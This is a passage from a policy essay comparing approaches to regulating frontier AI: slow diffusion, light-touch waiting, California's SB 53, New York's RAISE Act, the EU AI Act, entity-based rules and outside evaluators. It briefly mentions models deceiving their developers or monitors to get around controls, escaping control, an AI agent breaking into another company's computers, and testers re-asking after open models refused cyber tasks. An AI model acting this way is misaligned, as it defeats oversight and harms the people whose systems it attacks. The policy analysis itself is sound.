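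Software engineering is a better test, because adoption has gone furthest there. In the July 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan accepts that AI already writes most code. Yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He estimates that writing code is about a third of the job, deciding what to build is another third, and the rest is checking, delivering and taking responsibility for the result. As AI reduces the time spent writing code, engineers spend more time on the other two parts.

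His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether companies designed around AI from the start could automate much of the remaining work within ten years. This is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, because factory owners had to rebuild existing factories, while a new company can start with the better layout.

AI spread through programming within a few years, but the software industry has changed little in structure. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that using AI is different from deeply reorganising around it, and this reply holds up well for jobs and economic growth. The journalist Thompson, though a critic, agrees with them about the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). So far, American growth has been about average and unemployment has stayed below 5%.

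The reply is weaker evidence that institutions have time. AI-written filings could cause a backlog in courts, for instance, even if law firms don't reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept in their guide that one old source of delay has gone. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to become affordable, and many learned to use it at work in the meantime. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and they have to decide immediately whether to use it.

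Narayanan and Kapoor also say that self-improving AI would make their view more likely to be wrong. They doubt it would remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need to test products on real people. Still, faster AI research is a more direct challenge to their view than a high exam score.

### The light-touch school

The second school includes Adam Thierer, who has written about the pacing problem for years, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Its members argue that existing law covers much of the harm, and that lawmakers who act early will probably get the details wrong. This argument doesn't depend on slow diffusion.

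In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. American authorities can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls, and courts have already heard cases about discrimination by algorithms.

Early laws can also lock in bad classifications. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't belong to this school, give the example of a law that labels all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk". Such a law would impose the same duties on software that reads scanned forms as on software that decides who gets a job.

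Rinehart acknowledges that waiting also leaves companies unsure what the rules will be, which they dislike. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. Complying with one federal law is easier than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. But he would rather tolerate the uncertainty than end it with badly designed state laws.

The Trump administration favors a similar policy for a different reason. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). If AI is a race, every new duty on an American developer looks like a handicap. The controls in the White House Accord are voluntary, which fits this view.

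Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think a country gains power mainly by using AI well throughout its economy, and less by being first to build a model. They also think regulation can encourage adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online business, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to rapid growth in their use. For AI, they favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

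A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss one another's work, says that the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A legislature could therefore accept everything in the paper and still pass several AI laws.

Existing law works best when people can see what caused the harm. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because regulators took away its licence over safety. With social media, researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and the case for light-touch regulation is much stronger for the uses that resemble transport.

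### When waiting pays

Rinehart argues for waiting by using the idea of a real option from finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a mining company that owns land can leave the copper in the ground until it knows whether the price will rise. Rinehart thinks regulators hold a similar option. They can pass a rule now, or keep the power to pass it and learn more first.

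Suppose a new AI service advises people about their medicines. It has a 50% chance of being harmful, and if it is, it does $100 million of damage a year. A rule would prevent all of this damage but cost $40 million a year in compliance and lost benefits. After one year, everybody will know whether the service is harmful. The government plans for two years and can't repeal the rule during that time.

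- **Never regulating** costs $100 million on average, which is half of the $200 million that a harmful service would do over two years.
- **Regulating now** costs $80 million, or $40 million in each year.
- **Waiting a year** costs $70 million on average. The first year's damage averages $50 million, and there is a 50% chance of paying $40 million for the rule in the second year, which adds $20 million.

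A government that compared only "now" with "never" would pass the rule, although waiting is $10 million cheaper.

This result depends on the rule being hard to remove. If the government could drop it after a year, regulating now would cost $60 million on average ($40 million in the first year, plus the same $20 million in the second), which is less than waiting would cost. An expiry date could answer much of the light-touch argument, provided that lawmakers really reconsidered the rule when it expired. But a very strict rule might keep the service off the market, and then nobody would find out whether it was harmful.

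Now suppose that a harmful service also causes losses in the first year that no later rule can repair, such as permanent injuries. There is a 50% chance of these losses, so they raise the average loss from waiting by half their amount.

| Irreversible losses if the service is harmful | Average cost of waiting | Cost of a two-year rule now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $80 million | Wait |
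| $20 million | $80 million | $80 million | Equal |
| $60 million | $100 million | $80 million | Act now |

Acting early wins once the irreversible losses exceed $20 million.

A small chance of a catastrophe can also make acting early cheaper than waiting. In the first version of the example, without the permanent injuries, waiting saved $10 million. If that version also included a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the first year that the rule would prevent, acting early would be cheaper if the catastrophe cost more than $1 billion, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $100 billion.

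People's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by at least that much. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate it properly, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate it from. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. But without a reliable estimate, nobody can show that waiting would do less harm than restrictions, either.

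Rinehart answers that, for risks to human survival, detection matters more than prevention. That is true only if people can still do something about the danger after detecting it.

### Adaptation buffers

Slow diffusion offers little protection against criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can prepare quickly enough.

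In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called the time available to adapt an "adaptation buffer". It is the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this period well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep everyone from getting dangerous capabilities.

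The buffer often ends when somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. The release is irreversible because the developer can't withdraw the copies. The developer also can't see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate of the buffer for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways:

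- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Their safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

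The gap for AI in general is similar, at four to eight months, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the gap for cyberattacks stays at four to seven months, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" in September 2026, could be available to download between about January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

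Defenders also have to prepare for AI cyber capabilities that keep improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 1.8-fold in four months and 2.8-fold in seven. By the time an open model matches the leading closed model of a few months earlier, defenders already face more capable closed models. The newest models have since improved faster than AISI's estimate.

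No legislature is likely to start and finish a major law within such a buffer. It is mostly useful to those who already have money, staff and legal powers when the new capability appears. A large bank with a security team may adapt in time, but a small hospital that has to apply for funding first probably won't.

### Building resilience in time

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, built up before any particular danger appears. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives a more systematic account, in which society can respond to a harmful use of AI by avoiding it, defending against it or repairing the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, this could mean making the attack a crime, fixing the software flaws it would exploit, and keeping backups so that doctors can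 quickly recover their records.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, develop and compare possible responses, and carry out the ones they choose. People have to repeat the cycle because both the technology and its uses change. In the hospital example, a government laboratory might find that new models can break into common medical systems. Officials and hospitals would decide whether to replace the systems, repair them or disconnect them from the internet, and then pay for the work and do it. A society is more resilient if it can complete this cycle well, and with a buffer of a few months it must also complete it quickly.

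The history of computer security is somewhat encouraging. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have benefited from these programs because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think restricting AI could backfire by depriving defenders of useful tools.

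But they admit that the earlier transition was painful. At one point, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also accept that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. A free tool that finds flaws is of limited use to a hospital that has nobody to fix them.

They object most strongly to "extraordinary" measures. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal democratic process. An emergency order forbidding the release of open-weight models would do all three. AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because the main techniques for building it are widely known, while nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Governments trying to contain AI would have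 to keep extending their controls, and might eventually decide what researchers could publish.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience is compatible with milder restrictions, such as voluntary testing before release, which they think could help if it gave defenders more time to prepare. For example, if a developer first gave a new model to the people who protect power grids, they could start looking for flaws before attackers had it.

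They themselves describe the hardest problem for their position. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and companies to act on warnings. The American federal government isn't good at this. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and auditing requirements. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and they think this is why extraordinary measures look tempting.

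Narayanan told Persuasion that ordinary policymaking has to get faster. Researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media after it began to affect society on a large scale.

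## The case for proportionate rules built on developers' own safety work

One way to speed up policymaking is to leave lawmakers less to work out. AI developers already write safety frameworks, test their models and investigate incidents, and their engineers can change a test or a filter in weeks. Some people therefore want the law to build on this work. It would require developers to do the work and show it to outsiders, and penalize them if they broke their own rules. The duties would start light and become stricter as evidence of danger grew.

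These duties apply before anyone suffers harm, while liability under existing law applies only afterward. A company also couldn't opt out of them whenever it liked, the way signatories of the White House Accord can.

### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite supplied much of the theory for proportionate rules in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with advice and persuasion, because many companies will cooperate and punishing them too early makes them resentful. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator issues warnings, then imposes fines, then brings criminal charges, and finally takes away the company's licence. They drew this as a pyramid, with the gentlest and most used responses at the bottom. The severe responses matter even if the regulator almost never uses them, because a company is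 more likely to take advice from an inspector who could close it down.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the company faces punishment if it breaks them. A mine could write ventilation rules for its own tunnels instead of following national rules that suit a different kind of mine. Because companies and regulators may become too friendly, their proposal also called for public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and join the negotiations.

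Management-based regulation is a closely related approach. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, examines when it makes sense, with food safety as one example. An inspector can't see bacteria on meat, so American rules require processors to work out where contamination could happen, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records. This approach also seems to suit frontier AI because no single design would fit every developer's systems and nobody can measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. But a company's plan may serve the company better than the public, so someone still has to check it.

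In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be. A law can state a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, or a rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Specific rules are easy to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but they are harder to enforce and leave companies less certain about what they have to do.

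They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building expertise in government. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. Anthropic's experience supports this order. It dropped its own prespecified tests about a year after adopting them, so a law that had copied those tests in 2023 would soon have needed amending.

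The recommendation rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, so regulators shouldn't write the detailed rules themselves. The second is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so governments can't leave them alone. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they could design them. That is plausible, because finding a flaw in a plan is usually easier than writing a good plan, but an agency with hardly any AI specialists would struggle to do either.

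### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts a light version of this approach into law. According to the copy in the AGORA database, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is classed as *large*, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

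The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
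- escaped the control of its developer or user

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards, but the company must follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. This is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve the framework first.

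The company can also change the framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, which replaced a firm promise with a conditional one, as long as the company explained why.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is fairly narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths that result from a stolen model or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose an AI agent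 broke into another company's computers, much as in the July 2026 hack involving OpenAI's agents. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had deceived the developer in this way.

Much of the information the state collects stays secret. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the originals for five years. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers without the company punishing them, so the state has a way to learn about problems that a company leaves out.

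The legislature arrived at SB 53 by removing stronger provisions. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state board, required outside audits, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators also narrowed SB 53 itself. They dropped audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a problem lacks the protection an employee has.

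### Three companies under SB 53

Here is how the law would treat three imaginary companies.

| | Start-up | Large firm | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in largest training run | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Revenue last year | $40 million | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $400 million | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Status under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |

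The start-up is unusual because investors have given it enough money to train a very large model before it has many customers. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report dangers. It doesn't need a safety framework. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the state couldn't fine the start-up for hiding an incident. A more typical start-up, which builds an app and never trains a very large model, has no duties under the law.

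The large firm also has no obligations, even if hundreds of millions of people use its models. It would become a large frontier developer, and take on obligations, as soon as it began a training run that it intended to exceed 10²⁶ calculations.

The leading developer has the full set of duties. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. If it discovers that a model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, it must report this within 15 days, or within one day if people are in immediate danger.

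Californian business groups objected to the law, arguing that its rules should depend on how risky a model is, regardless of the developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that smaller companies can build powerful models. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The law does base fines on the severity of the violation. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass another law.

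To keep the law from falling too far behind AI progress, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This is a modest form of planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to review a rule and gather evidence for the review. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer directly. Under the final law, however, a recommended change takes effect only if the legislature acts on it, which could take long enough for the new definition to be outdated too.

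### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

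New York has also given itself more capacity to enforce the law and adapt it. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. Large developers will fund the office and must register with it, renewing at least every two years. The office can write regulations and consider new reporting or publication requirements without waiting for the legislature. This arrangement fits the theory of Schuett and colleagues better than California's does, as long as the office can hire people who understand AI.

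The European Union goes further by regulating the safety work itself. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the danger of large and widespread harm from the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattacks. A model is normally considered to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* lists that figure as under review. All three imaginary companies would be above the EU threshold if they offered their models in Europe.

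A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, companies that sign the code must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also normally let independent evaluators test a new model. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, can use its own methods, but it has to show that they adequately meet the Act's requirements and may get more questions from regulators.

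| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main safety duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
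| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The leading developer in the example has revenue of $20 billion, so a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. A $1 million fine would be 0.005% of its revenue, or about what it takes in every 26 minutes. The smaller fine may still embarrass the company, but the money alone probably wouldn't stop it from releasing a model early if it stood to make much more by doing so.

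The EU also has enforcement powers much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Its AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make any promises a company offers during it legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If that isn't enough, the office can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also demand documents and access to the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California can sue over a broken promise, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a dangerous model off the market.

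### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under laws with a computing threshold, a company's duties depend on how it trained a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing them on the company itself. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. This would reverse part of the result under SB 53, because the large firm in the example, which spends $3 billion, would have duties and the start-up, which spends $400 million, would have none.

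They compare this to how the United States regulates drugs and banks. A regulator can approve one drug at a time because a pill doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can quickly become dangerous if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI is more like banking because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and attackers keep looking for new ways in.

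A law that regulates the company can cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm that the company failed to protect, then use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can carry out long projects but knows little about pathogens, and a less capable one has that knowledge.

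It also avoids arguments about what counts as a "new" model. A developer may retrain a model slightly, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer before answering, and requiring a full safety report after every small change would be unreasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company instead disclose at regular intervals what new capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. It would also report any major decision made between disclosures that was likely to make its AI much more capable or more dangerous.

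One alternative is to regulate how people use AI, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to arise. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a customer usually can't detect a tendency to deceive that developed during training, let alone fix it. Rules about use can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring and lending. Under a plausible reading, an employer who posted a job on social media would have needed these documents, because an algorithm helped decide who saw the post.

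A company could try to avoid an entity-based law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with methods they already use in banking and labour law, especially because an attempt would be easy to notice among the few companies at the frontier.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. They admit they have no very good solution, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This problem matters more now that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones at carrying out cyberattacks. An entity-based law could help the public learn about a danger when it first appears at a large company, but it couldn't control everyone who later downloads a similar model.

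SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers companies that train a sufficiently large model, but many of the duties it imposes concern the company's own conduct, including security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan called this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Many safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which set a response before there is evidence that it is needed. A company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then it won't release the model until safeguards reliably prevent this. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term in a 2024 essay for Carnegie, presented such commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing AI development before that is necessary.

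People who disagree about the future can often accept the same commitment without first persuading each other. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help with biological weapons expects to pay only for the testing, and someone who thinks it will happen next year gets safeguards if it does.

If-then commitments can also remove much of the institutional lag, because people decide how to respond before they recognise the hazard. Suppose testers need one month to confirm a new capability, legislators then need two years to agree on a response, and a comparable open model appears after six months. The legislators would respond 19 months after the open model appeared. A company that had already agreed on its response could act after one month, leaving five months to limit access and help defenders prepare.

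This requires people to recognise when the "if" has come true, but tests are often unclear. One solution is for a company to act when it can't rule out the capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. The "then" also has to be achievable. A company that promises safeguards nobody has invented yet may have to choose between stopping and rewriting the promise.

SB 53 gives these commitments legal force, since a framework must describe the company's thresholds and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. But this also gives companies a reason to be vague. The state can penalise a company for breaking a precise promise to pause, but it would be very hard to prove that a company failed to "strongly consider" pausing. New York requires detail, which should help a little. The EU's approach is more robust, because companies there must reduce the risk whether or not they promised to.

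Lawmakers could also write if-then commitments into statutes. For example, a law could impose stricter duties automatically once a government laboratory confirms that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. SB 53 has no provision like this. It lets companies choose their own triggers, and California would have to pass a new law to tighten the law's duties.

### Why start with transparency

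In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains why his company supported disclosure laws in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it didn't know what form these risks would take, how best to test for them, or which safeguards would work. A detailed law might have made companies do a lot of useless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers.

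Anthropic therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Scientists and the public would see risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could later use this evidence to write laws that targeted the worst ones. On this view, transparency is a response to the Collingridge dilemma, because governments give up fairly little early on to learn what they will need to control.

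The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 reached a similar conclusion, partly because of the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it, which helped delay an effective response. If AI developers must publish their risk assessments, and employees can safely report omissions, developers should find it harder to hide risks in the same way.

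Anthropic gave another reason in its letter supporting SB 53. As models become more powerful, companies may face more pressure to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with their rivals. A law can reduce this pressure by setting the same requirements for all of them. Anthropic also wrote that the law would formalise what it and several competitors already did, so compliance would cost them relatively little. That makes its support weaker evidence that the law is strict enough, but suggests that the duties are practical.

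### The objection that disclosure prevents nothing

Under SB 53, a company could publish an honest report about a dangerous model and then legally release the model anyway, if its framework allowed it. According to the legislature's own analysis, the law doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it could give people a false sense of security, and critics could say the same of SB 53, which mostly requires documents.

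Defenders can reply that SB 53 does more than require disclosure. A large developer must follow its published framework, and it may not make misleading claims about the framework or stop its risk staff from reporting serious dangers. Publication also helps others act. Customers can choose another supplier, researchers can point out a weak test, and legislators can find out which companies have the best safeguards and make them compulsory for the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty and disagreement about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now.

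This is a good reply when harm builds up gradually and someone has the power to act on the information. For example, if several companies reported that their models had begun to deceive their monitors, New York's office could demand more detailed reports, and the EU could order changes. The reply is much weaker when the first clear evidence is a catastrophe, because an incident report due within 15 days would come after people had already died.

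Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough. He believes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, proved that the risks are already here, and that biological risks may soon follow. He wants governments to require outside testing and to have the power to block releases. Supporters of transparency had planned for rules to tighten in this way, but Amodei worries that even the steps governments have begun to take are at least a year behind the technology.

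## The case for outside examiners with power to block a release

Under SB 53, the company that builds a model also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Some people object to this even when the company is honest, because by the time a model is ready for testing, its developer has spent heavily on it and rivals are preparing their own releases. Staff who get an unclear test result therefore have a reason to read it favourably. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that companies have no real standard to meet if they can define safety themselves.

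American officials already block models without a law designed for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The paper cites legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A statute could therefore protect developers as well as the public by setting out what evidence justifies a block and how a company can appeal.

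Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all called for outside testing. But they wanted different institutions to have the final say. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. Within the United States, most proposals follow one of four designs.

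| | Aviation-style agency | Industry-funded body | Licensed private auditors | New expert agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tests | Developers and outside evaluators, for four risks named in law | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Competing auditors, working to a public standard | The agency |
| Who pays | The developer, a pooled fund or the government | Mostly the industry | Usually the developer | Congress, or companies through fees that Congress sets |
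| Who can block a release | The agency, directly or through a court | The body, once its review becomes mandatory | The government, after an auditor's warning | The agency or a court, if the statute allows it |
| How often the tests change | Whenever developers or evaluators revise them | Perhaps every quarter | Whenever auditors improve them | Whenever the agency revises its rules |

### An agency like the Federal Aviation Administration

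An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Amodei wants something similar for the most capable AI models, and in June Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Of the three imaginary companies in the previous section, the leading developer and the large firm would have duties, but the start-up would not, even though California counts it as a frontier developer.

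Each covered developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, give that evaluator the unredacted report and access to its most capable models, and answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about how large the risks are.

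A government agency could step in on any of four grounds:

- The developer hadn't completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that people were already using. Anthropic lists several options for preventing abuse of this power, including one that would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

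That limit makes the proposed agency much less like the FAA than the comparison suggests. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft because its own engineers think the design is unsafe. The proposed agency would have no grounds to block a model if the paperwork was in order and neither the company nor its evaluator reported a significant danger. Anthropic says that a government agency would ideally carry out the evaluations itself. But even the FAA depends on manufacturers for much of its work, and it had delegated a lot of the inspection of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed.

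An agency also needs staff who can evaluate these models, and many people with that skill have worked for developers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI testing and standards, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July after about three months. An office with that much turnover would struggle to overrule a developer on a technical question.

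### A body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants the AI industry to fund a body that can afford such people. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

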